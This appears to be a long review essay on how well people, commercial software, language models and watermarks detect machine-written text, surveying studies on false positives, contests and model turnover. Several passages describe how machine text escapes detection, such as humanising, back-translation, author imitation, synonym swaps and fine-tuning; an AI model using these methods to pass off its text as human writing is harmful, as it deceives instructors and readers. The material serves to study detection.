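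Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, criticised the AUROC bound for treating human writing as one "monolithic" distribution. This is slightly unfair, since Sadasivan and colleagues had said their human distribution could represent a single person or group. The criticism also applies to the more hopeful result, which compares one human distribution with one machine distribution. In practice, whoever runs a detector rarely knows which human distribution to use.

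Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, worked out what follows when the detector knows how the model writes but not how the particular student does. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine essays, and a tenth of students write so much like the model that the TV between their essays and the model's is at most 0.05. Even if the model never improves, the detector's false positive rate for those students must be at least 80% − 5%, or 75%. If it never falsely flags anyone else, its average false positive rate is still at least 7.5%, which means about 750 false accusations or more if 10,000 students each submit one honest essay.

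A university could instead require that the false positive rate be at most 1% for every student. If the smallest distance between any student's writing and the model's is 0.05, the detector can then catch at most 6% of machine essays.

Garland chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. A distance of 0.05 is very small for a whole essay, since the 25 independent sentences in the earlier example differ in just one trait and are 0.69 apart. A student at 0.05 would have to write like the model in almost every respect a detector could use, including word choice, sentence length and the order of the argument. The high false positive rates found in some studies don't prove that such students are common, because a poor detector can confuse two kinds of writing that a better one could separate. The argument does show that good average accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy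 for any particular student.

The remedy is to collect more evidence than one finished text. Earlier essays by the same student would give the detector examples of how she writes, and drafts would show how the essay developed. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, an interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Schnell notes that the interrogator can choose each question after hearing the last answer, whereas a detector has to work with a fixed text. An instructor can question a student about her argument in the same way. This tests whether she understands the essay rather than who wrote it, but her understanding may be what the instructor wanted to check.

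### Why the theorems are not forecasts

Both theorems concern an ideal detector that knows the exact probability of every possible text from each source. Nobody knows these probabilities, because even a short essay has far too many possible versions to estimate them one by one. Real detectors learn from samples, so they can fall well short of the ideal, and they may fail on kinds of writing missing from the samples. The theorems also don't specify how much human and machine writing differ.

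Sadasivan and colleagues supplied that missing step by assuming that more advanced models will imitate people more closely. They supported the assumption with two small experiments. In one, larger neural networks came closer to matching an artificial source of three-symbol sequences. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human text from the web. So that they could estimate the distance between the two, they sorted the model's whole vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word or word fragment with its group's label. The larger models were closer to the human text. But this replacement discards most of the information a detector could use, so the true distances may be much larger and may not follow the same trend. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict text, whereas today's chatbots go through further training that can give them a recognisable style.

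*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection "a transient phenomenon" that will last only until models come close enough to human writing. That would follow if the distance shrank to zero, but the same formula also holds if the distance levels off at 0.3, or if it grows because developers train their models to write in a way that few people do. Researchers can find out which is happening only by testing detectors on successive generations of models.

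## How well have people and software detected machine-written text?

The first detectors for chatbot text made many mistakes, and so did most readers. In more recent tests, experienced readers and the best commercial software have detected ordinary chatbot text with very few errors. They do worse when someone disguises the text.

### How detectors work

Some detectors rely on likelihood. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a fairly probable next word. After "The meeting has moved to", it might give "Thursday" a probability of 10% and "Norway" a probability of 0.01%. The detector runs a text through a language model of its own and records how probable that model finds each word, given the words before it. The simplest version takes the average

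$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ words, and flags the text if the average is high. Perplexity is the same measure turned upside down, so predictable text has low perplexity.

DetectGPT, a more elaborate method, changes a few words and measures how far the text's likelihood drops under a language model. The drop tends to be larger for machine text, because the machine chose probable words in the first place. Binoculars compares the predictions of two models. None of these methods requires training on samples of machine writing, but they can misclassify predictable human writing as machine text.

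Trained classifiers instead learn from many texts labelled "human" or "machine". They can use any difference between the two groups, including accidental ones. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a classifier for separating people's worked solutions from a model's. It was trained on mathematics problems, where the model, DeepSeek-R1, usually added a "Final Answer" label. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on similar problems, but 0.69 on the real test, which was mostly about business, finance and coding and never contained the label. Condrey got 0.85 by having two Claude models judge each text and using a classifier only when they disagreed.

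Even a very small classifier can score very well on text similar to its training data. In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Thorat (2026) trained one on forum posts written by people and texts written by models in assigned personas. Its AUROC was 0.9999 on other texts from the same collection but 0.69 on a more varied collection.

### From Grover to the first chatbots

Grover, a 2019 language model that wrote fake news articles, was also the best detector of its own articles. It told them from real news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. Its developers found that a model's text tends to drift away from human writing as the model builds on its own earlier words. The usual remedy, which stops the model from choosing very unlikely words, also leaves a pattern. A detector similar to the generator can pick up both, which the developers saw as a reason to release strong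 generators publicly. Most companies now keep their leading models private, so outside detectors have to work without access to them.

People had more trouble than software. In 2021, Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers were about as accurate as guessing when they tried to tell text by GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model, from text by people.

OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if a chatbot had written 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector would have flagged about 26 of them, along with about 81 of the 900 written by people. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

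Some writers were much more likely than others to be falsely accused. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers (recounted in Shill and Nandi, 2026, *Attacking Only Half the Data*). A likely reason is that learners use common words and simple constructions, which likelihood-based detectors score as predictable. Later tests have mostly used text by fluent writers, so their better results may not hold for learners.

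### Readers who often use chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested readers on newer models in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They took 150 articles from eight American publications, including *National Geographic* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and had models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. Readers judged the articles in batches of 60, half written by humans and half by models. The readers explained every verdict but never learned which ones were wrong.

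Four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing judged the first batch of articles. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they were practically guessing, yet they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers who often used chatbots to write or edit flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 3% of the human ones.

Those five judged all 300 articles. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, a then-new OpenAI reasoning model, wrote half of them. Two of the five batches contained machine articles disguised by paraphrasing or by "humanising", which means rewriting a text to seem more like a person's. The majority verdict was wrong on one article, an undisguised one by o1-pro.

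The experts were less reliable individually. One relied too much on signs of informality and caught only 17% of o1-pro's undisguised articles and none of its humanised ones. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Voting helps because different readers tend to make different mistakes. If five readers were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99% of the time.

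The experts looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. With o1-pro, they also looked for signs of human writing, such as repeating "says" where a model would switch to "notes" or "explains". The other readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. People make more grammatical mistakes than models, but these readers expected the opposite.

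Russell and colleagues used only five experts, but these don't seem to be a lucky selection from a large pool. One of the first five readers they tried was an almost perfect judge who edited chatbot text every day. They then recruited four more people with similar habits, and all four did well. The experts' majority vote didn't label any of the 150 human articles as machine-written, though its true error rate on human text could still be as high as about 2%. The method is also expensive, because each vote needs five readers, who earned $2 each per text.

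With a guide to the clues the experts used, GPT-4o detected at least 80% of the machine-written articles in each of the first four batches, but only 3% of the humanised ones.

### Commercial detectors

Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell detectors. Pangram and Originality.ai use trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text. Other companies, such as StealthGPT, sell tools for making machine text seem human-written. The sellers often base their accuracy claims on private data, so independent tests are important.

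On the 300 articles in Russell and colleagues' study, Pangram caught 98% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 2% of human ones. GPTZero caught 85% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. The difference in detection came mostly from the humanised articles, of which Pangram caught 90% and GPTZero 47%. Binoculars, set to rarely flag human articles, caught 40% of machine articles overall and none of the humanised ones.

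Jabarian and Imas (2025), who declared no conflicts of interest, ran a much larger test in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote a matching set. In every genre, Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of each model's texts. GPTZero and Originality.ai were nearly as good on long passages, but on short reviews they wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of human texts and missed up to 7% of machine ones.

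A free classifier trained on GPT-2's output wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human texts, depending on the genre. Judging the whole field by old free detectors would therefore give a very poor impression of it.

These results are partly a best case, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cut-off separately for each genre, using the same texts they then tested it on. Pangram's cut-off, for example, was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and almost 1 for novels, so a score of 0.5 would have classed a review as machine-written but a novel as human-written. However, Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram's errors on medium and long passages stayed close to zero with cut-offs fixed in advance.

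Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-offs to maximise the share of machine texts caught minus the false positive rate. This treats one percentage point of false accusations as no worse than one point of missed machine text, and few universities would agree. They therefore suggest that an institution first set the highest false positive rate it will accept, then adjust each detector to meet that cap and compare how much machine text the detectors still catch. With a cap of 0.5%, which would still allow 50 false accusations in 10,000 honest essays, only Pangram detected machine text well.

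### Detector builders against text producers

Two academic contests run an open version of the competition between sellers of detectors and sellers of humanisers. Entrants at PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, build detectors, and entrants at its partner ELOQUENT try to produce machine text that the detectors miss. In 2024 each detector had to pick the human text from a pair of one human and one machine text. This proved easy, so since 2025 detectors have had to judge one text at a time.

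*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how 24 detectors did on essays, news and nineteenth-century fiction. The winner wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of machine texts. The runner-up wrongly flagged 2% and missed 10.7%. Only eight entries beat a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases, which wrongly flagged 10.6% and missed 9.3%. Binoculars, which the organisers ran for comparison, wrongly flagged 26% and missed 17%.

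One entry flagged every human text as machine-written. It still got a mean score of 0.87 out of 1 and finished ahead of three others, partly because the test contained far more machine texts than human ones.

ELOQUENT's entrants received summaries of 22 human texts and had models write new texts from them. The most successful methods translated the new texts into another language and back, and the average detector missed over 60% of the results. It missed only 8% when the model was given a persona. The organisers also tested their own disguises. Telling a model to write like a seven-year-old fooled most detectors, but not the winning one. The winner's one serious weakness was text from a paraphrasing program called DIPPER, of which it missed 42%, but DIPPER often produced gibberish, so it would have been of little use as a disguise.

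On average, the detectors also wrongly flagged 15% of ELOQUENT's 22 human texts. Two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, can account for at most 9 percentage points of this, though the organisers attribute all of it to them. The remaining errors include some by the entry that flagged everything.

Mixed authorship was much harder to detect. In a separate task, detectors had to sort texts into six categories, such as human text polished by a machine and machine text edited by a person. The best of 21 entries scored 0.65 out of 1. These categories are often closer to what a university needs to know than whether a text is "human or machine".

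Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, still considered machine text hard to detect when its subject was unfamiliar or its style was disguised. In the 2026 contest, the models had to disguise their style by imitating a specific human author, and the test could include new models and unknown disguises, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026).

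Thorat came second with a mean score of 0.974, and the same detector scored 0.911 on texts from ELOQUENT's entrants. A different classifier he had trained on the same texts scored only 0.882. Condrey, who entered for the company WritersLogic, came seventh with an AUROC of 0.891, although the same system had scored 0.979 on the 2025 test. Imitation may explain much of that drop, but other things also changed between the two tests.

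### Epoch AI's test of June 2026

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors on text from recent models, with and without imitation. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 well-known authors, five from each. A third of the passages came from blogs, a third from fiction and a third from scientific papers, and all predated 2022.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote something new in that style, on a subject it chose. For the second, it received only a short request on the same subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 passages of each kind. Epoch removed titles and headings so that the detectors couldn't rely on formatting, and used each detector's default settings.

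| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted text missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| – blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| – fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| – scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

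The detectors caught almost everything that the models wrote from a plain request, and only Originality.ai produced false positives, 16 of them on fiction. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 495 independent passages, so a perfect record on that many doesn't show that the rate is zero.

The true rate could be higher still, because passages by the same author aren't independent. If a detector always gave the same verdict on all five passages by an author, there would really be only 99 tests, and a rate of 3% would be possible. The human passages were also published work by experienced writers. Detector companies could have trained on some of them, and students may write quite differently.

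Imitation required only five sample passages and an instruction, but it helped far more text escape detection. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors, possibly because its strict conventions leave people and models fewer ways to differ. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, or 48%, although with so few passages the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

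Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" if it seems to be part human and part machine, and Epoch counted this label as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the share of imitations missed to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Epoch did not test other disguises, such as paraphrasing or editing by hand.

### Why published scores disagree

A detector that is nearly perfect in one study can be close to useless in another, and both results may be correct. Shill and Nandi examined several reasons for this in October 2026, using nine openly available detectors and texts collected in 2024. They didn't test the commercial detectors.

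Text length is one reason. Shill and Nandi set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of ordinary human texts. At that setting, Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, caught 72% of machine texts at full length but only 32% when they were cut to 50 words. RADAR, a trained classifier, seemed to improve on short texts, from 24% to 74%. But it also flagged 61% of 50-word human texts, so reporting only the machine texts it caught would have made it look suitable for short texts when it wasn't.

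The choice of model matters even more. Binoculars had a perfect AUROC of 1 on ChatGPT's text but 0.43, which is worse than guessing, on text from MPT, an older model that chose its words partly at random. Most people who want to pass off machine text as their own use a chatbot, so the first figure is more relevant to a lecturer. The choice of human texts can matter just as much, as the TOEFL essays showed.

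A detector's results also depend on how a study summarises the errors. When DIPPER paraphrased the machine texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, but the share it caught at the strict cut-off fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing had made the machine texts' scores more alike, so more of them ranked above a typical human text but fewer passed the cut-off. A lecturer who can't risk false accusations would care about the share caught at the strict cut-off.

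Shill and Nandi's main criticism is that researchers usually alter only the machine texts and then compare them with unaltered human ones. One common alteration inserts invisible characters between the letters. A simple likelihood-based detector had an AUROC of 0.75 on unaltered text. Its AUROC rose to 0.996 when only the machine texts contained invisible characters, because it was detecting those characters rather than who wrote the text. When both kinds of text contained them, its AUROC fell to 0.58, and it flagged 98% of the altered human texts.

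Of 162 combinations of detector, alteration and text collection, 39 showed a higher AUROC when only the machine texts were altered, but none showed a statistically significant gain when the human texts were altered too.

Few honest writers put invisible characters between their letters, so the 98% rate doesn't predict how often people will face false accusations. The problem is also easy to prevent, since removing the characters before running the detector brought the rate back to 1%. Correcting human text with AI is a more realistic problem. Shill and Nandi cite a 2025 experiment by Saha and Feizi in which a model lightly edited people's writing, and the share that one older detector flagged rose from 7% to 41%. Whether those flags are errors depends partly on whether the reader objects to AI editing. Epoch's human passages had no such editing, so its low false positive rates don't apply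 to AI-edited writing.

Replacing words with synonyms is harder to undo, because the original words are gone. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words, the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%. Detection rates fell most for likelihood-based detectors, because a synonym is usually less predictable than the model's original word. They fell much less for the trained classifiers, which had caught only about a quarter of the machine texts before the replacement.

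## Does machine-written text get harder to detect as models improve?

Text from newer models is somewhat harder to catch with a detector that stays the same. But newer models are also much better detectors, and in the most direct test so far, their ability to detect machine-written text improved faster than their own text became harder to detect.

### Fifteen models judging one another

In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 models both write and judge texts. Two models date from 2023 and early 2024 (including GPT-3.5), five from 2024–25 (including GPT-4o), and eight from 2026 (including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

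The researchers started with 1,000 human texts from a public collection and wrote a matching prompt for each. One prompt asked for 150 to 300 words on how gases behave under the ideal gas law. Every model answered all 1,000 prompts in prose without headings or lists, so that formatting wouldn't reveal which texts were machine-written. Every model then judged the human texts and all 15,000 machine texts, including its own, answering "human" or "machine" and explaining why, which produced about 233,000 usable verdicts.

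The table gives the judges' average accuracy when half of the texts are human and half are machine-written, so guessing would score 50%.

| Machine texts written by | Judges from 2023–24 | Judges from 2024–25 | Judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2023–24 | 51.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Models from 2024–25 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| Models from 2026 | 52.6% | 57.7% | 91.5% |

When models judged text written by models of their own generation, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 61.9% and then to 91.5%. If writing had improved faster than judging, accuracy would have fallen. Replacing the 2024–25 writers with the 2026 ones lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while replacing the 2024–25 judges with the 2026 ones raised it by about 33.

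The earliest judges labeled more than 80% of the machine texts as human. The 2024–25 judges flagged more texts as machine-written, but rather indiscriminately, and were wrong about 36.5% of the human texts. The 2026 judges wrongly flagged only 3.6% of the human texts, which is still far too many for use at a university.

Judges that stayed the same missed more of the text from newer models. The 2024–25 judges missed 39.6% of the machine texts from their own generation and 48.1% of those from 2026. Even the 2026 judges' miss rate more than doubled, from 6.1% on the 2024–25 texts to 13.4% on the 2026 texts. A person who learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing and then stopped reading chatbot text would probably also miss more of the text from newer models.

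The change in accuracy varied widely between judges. Newer text was barely harder for the best judges. GPT-5.5's accuracy, for example, went from 98.9% on the 2024–25 texts to 98.8% on the newest ones. Three of the eight 2026 judges (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and GLM-5.1) account for more than four fifths of the group's decline.

Unlike Grover in 2019, the models also had no general advantage in recognising their own writing. None of the 15 scored highest on its own texts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge overall, did worst on the texts it had written.

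The main limit of this experiment is that the judges were trying to detect machine text, but nobody asked the models writing it to sound human or trained them to get past a detector. They answered simple prompts in their default style. The older groups are also small. One of the five 2024–25 judges, Qwen2.5-72B, called almost every machine text human, which lowers the group's average.

The 2026 models may also have seen the human texts during training, because those texts were public. A judge that recognised them could score very well by answering "machine" to everything else.

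Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found the same improvement with more judges and a check for memorisation. They gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same 860 documents. Accuracy at telling who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, and had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' general capability. Many of these documents were public too, but on 200 stories that appeared after the judges' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction, so memorisation probably explains little of the improvement.

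The best general-purpose models have caught up with commercial detectors. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of wholly machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram. Gemini had only a prompt and the text, with no samples for comparison. At least in this case, general progress in AI has improved detection without anyone having to build a specialized detector.

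### When a detector falls behind

After a new model comes out, trained detectors don't improve until someone collects its text and retrains them. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) measures what happens before then.

Researchers took 4,000 abstracts published in the scientific journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba rewrite the abstracts by reducing each one to its key points and then expanding those points into a new abstract. The models were released between June 2023 and August 2026. The researchers then trained classifiers on the rewrites and set each classifier to flag 1% of human abstracts.

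Classifiers trained on a particular model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's other rewrites. Classifiers trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of a new model's rewrites in 18 of 20 cases. But they caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. A classifier trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards.

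The older classifiers missed the newer models' rewrites because those models used words differently, not because their text had become more human. Detection tended to fail between models whose word frequencies were very different. It also failed in the other direction, as classifiers trained on the three newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, and that doesn't suggest GPT-4 writes more like a person than its successors do. A classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97% of that model's rewrites, so they still differed from human abstracts in ways that software could learn.

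Nakajima and Mizuno had difficulty covering every model at once. When they ran all 23 classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts, because each classifier added its own false alarms. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Tightening the cut-offs of the 23 separate classifiers reduced their false alarms to a similar level, but they then missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

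The researchers also sent 400 rewrites by each model to the version of Pangram on sale in September 2026. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it classified as fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for Muse-Glimmer, and had no significant relationship with the models' release dates. With only 23 models, a modest trend could easily go unnoticed, but a steady move towards undetectable text should have shown up.

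Retraining detectors usually helps. According to *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), Pangram classified 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as human-written shortly after that model came out, and did much better after an update in May 2026. In *SnapJudge* (2026), detectors for mathematical papers caught 27% to 43% of Claude Opus 5.5's passages at a very strict cut-off, depending on the type of passage and input. Retraining with a little text from the newest models, including 881 passages by Opus 5.5, raised the share caught to 42% to 68%.

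Sometimes the clue a detector uses disappears. The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) relies on the links between sentences varying more in machine text than in human text. It was about 90% accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without having been trained on text from either. It did poorly on GPT-5, whose sentences seem to follow one another too evenly for this method, and training on GPT-5's text only partly fixed the problem. Again, GPT-5's text had become less like that of older models without necessarily becoming more like human writing.

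Other failures depend on what the classifier learned from and have little to do with how advanced the models are. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 30 measurable features, such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs, then tested them on text from three models that came out after the training texts. A classifier trained on data from the PAN contest missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts but under 1% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Another, trained on data from the COLING contest, missed 3% of GPT-5.2's texts but 18% of Gemini's.

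Even the low figures for the COLING classifier are less impressive than they look. The test of new models contained no human texts, and in an earlier test the same classifier had wrongly flagged 74% of human texts (2,753 of 3,720). It had learned to treat one-paragraph texts as probably machine-written.

A change of subject can be just as damaging. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, used a collection covering ten kinds of text, such as news and Yelp reviews. They trained a classifier on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each kind in turn. The same pool of models wrote the machine texts throughout. The classifier labelled 60% of the human texts as machine-written with at least 95% confidence.

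With the cut-off reset to allow 1% false positives on each new kind of text, the classifier caught 59% of machine texts on average, compared with 80% when it had been trained on every kind. Researchers who changed both the models and the subject matter could easily mistake this kind of failure for an improvement in the models' writing. General-purpose models may handle new kinds of text better partly because they were trained on so many kinds of human writing, though neither Yuan's nor Desai's experiment tests this.

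### Models trained on one author

In the studies discussed so far, the models mostly wrote in their default style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested the effect of retraining a model instead of just asking it to imitate a style, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

Researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and compared their work with that of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and chatbots produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. At first, the researchers gave the chatbots instructions and examples of each author's work. Then, for 30 of the authors, they fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means they continued its training on that author's complete works.

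Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted chatbots but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the chatbot excerpts and none of the fine-tuned models' excerpts. Neither detector flagged any of the excerpts written by people.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), expert writers also compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine-written, without knowing which was which. None of the pairs included the judge's own writing. The experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted chatbots, but after the models were fine-tuned, they preferred the machine's in 62%. Before fine-tuning, they tended to dislike the excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like. Features such as clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterward.

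The fine-tuned models were no more advanced than the prompted ones. Both were older than the models in Epoch AI's 2026 test, where Pangram still caught 90% of imitations based on five sample passages. The way a model is trained can therefore matter much more for detection than how capable it is. Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text to fill a novel cost a median of $81 per author.

However, the 3% figure doesn't show that the excerpts were indistinguishable from human writing, because Chakrabarty and colleagues used existing detectors and didn't train one on the fine-tuned models' output. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but a classifier trained on those rewrites caught nearly all of them.

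### Is post-training what gives models away?

These results suggest that detectors mostly recognise a style that comes from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. A model without post-training, called a base model, can continue a contract or a teenager's diary in roughly the manner of the original. Post-training teaches it to answer like a helpful assistant, which makes certain phrases and ways of organising an answer more common. If this explanation is right, chatbots are easy to detect today because of how companies train them, even though the underlying models could imitate people much better.

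One prediction is that post-training should make a model easier to detect. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) reports that training a small model, Llama-7B, on human feedback improved its answers but also made them longer, more repetitive and easier for both kinds of detector in the study to catch. Sadasivan and colleagues had assumed that better models would imitate people more closely, but this model became easier to recognise as it got better at its task.

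Commercial detectors also score text from base models and chatbots very differently. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had the base and chatbot versions of Llama-3-8B continue passages from a human-written opening sentence. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's text a 97% probability of being human and the chatbot's text 30%, while Pangram gave them 99% and 17%. Llama-3-8B is a small model and far weaker than the chatbots that Pangram reliably catches, so text doesn't have to come from an especially capable model to look human to these detectors.

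But base models' text still differs from human text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained a detector on base-model text and several kinds of post-trained text. It was 97.33% accurate on the base model and 100% on some of the post-trained ones. The test was small, so the gap between those figures reflects only a handful of texts. Still, if the assistant style were the only thing to detect, accuracy on the base model should have been close to 50%. Commercial detectors probably miss base-model text because they are trained mostly on text from chatbots, which are what their customers worry about.

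I think the evidence supports a limited version of the explanation, in which today's commercial detectors rely heavily on the style models acquire in post-training, but a better-trained detector could still find other signs of machine writing if that style were removed. It is much less clear how strong those signs would be and whether they weaken as models improve.

The fine-tuning experiment can't settle this, because training on an author's books both weakens the assistant style and gives the model far more information about how that author writes. Researchers could separate the two effects by fine-tuning a chatbot on a wide mixture of human writing that leaves out the author it will later imitate. If detectors still missed its text, losing the assistant style would be enough to escape detection. If they caught it, escaping detection would depend on learning to imitate the particular author,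 which would count against the explanation.

Another test would be to train a new detector on text from fine-tuned models and try it on authors it had never seen. If it caught nearly all of the machine text while flagging under 1% of the human text, the models would have a weakness in imitation that has little to do with sounding like an assistant.

Measuring the trend would require comparing successive base models, using a new detector for each one, trained on the same amount of text and set to the same false positive rate. If these detectors kept catching nearly everything, better prediction would not be making machine text similar enough to human text to escape detection. If they caught less with each generation, the assumption behind Sadasivan and colleagues' forecast would look right, and chatbots' text would eventually be detectable only for as long as companies kept training them to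 write in a recognisable style.

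## What changes when the model marks its own text?

A company can watermark its model's text with a statistical pattern in the word choices that only someone with a secret key can detect. It then doesn't have to rely on the model having a recognisable style.

This works because the software running a language model uses a random number when it picks each word. Watermarking software instead computes that number from the secret key and the preceding words. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and test whether the words fit the numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi in place of dice. The players wouldn't notice the difference, but someone who knew pi could recognise the sequence of moves afterwards.

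Raschka points out in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that a company can add a watermark without retraining, because watermarking changes only the final step of picking a word, not the model itself.

### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is easy to analyse. Before the model picks a word, a program uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into random-looking green and red halves. The split can also depend on a secret key. The program then raises the scores of the green words, and the model picks as usual. Because the split changes with the previous word, "overcast" might be green after "and" but red after "was".

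The detector doesn't need the model. It recomputes every split and counts the green words. Someone writing without knowledge of the splits should use a green word about half the time, as if tossing a coin. Models actually choose tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. If $G$ of a text's $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}},$$

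which measures how far the count is above half, in standard deviations.

Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.07, so z is 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.24. About one human-written text in 100,000 would score this high by chance.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging texts with a z above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They tested this on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small language model. On average, nearly 160 of the 200 tokens were green, and the test caught 98.4% of the passages without flagging any human text. A few hundred human texts are too few to confirm a rate as low as 3 in 100,000, so that figure comes from a calculation.

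At that rate, a university would accuse about one honest student in 30,000. A student's style makes almost no difference, because the splits don't depend on how people write. The students in Garland's calculation who write very much like the model would be at no more risk than anyone else, and the same is true of people writing in a second language.

Repetition is an exception, because if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an essay that uses the full name 50 times gets 50 green words from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues correct for this by counting each repeated pair only once.

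The watermark has little effect where one word is much more likely than any other. After "Barack", for example, the model will write "Obama" whatever its colour. Most of the passages the test missed were of this kind, including near-copies of memorised text and strings of dates and times in a fixed format.

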